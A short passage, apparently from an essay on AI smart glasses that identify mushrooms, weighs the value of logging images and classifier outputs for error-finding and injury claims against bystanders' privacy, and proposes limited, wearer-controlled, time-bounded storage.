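Logs are useful under both approaches, provided that the right people can read them. A maker can use stored images and outputs to find which mushrooms its classifier confuses, and an injured user can use them to show what was on the display before she cooked. But a log of everything a pair of glasses records also contains the faces of strangers who never agreed to be in it. It would be safer for glasses to keep the image and label only when the wearer asks for a report that could do serious harm if wrong, to store them on her own device, and to delete them after a fixed period unless she complains.
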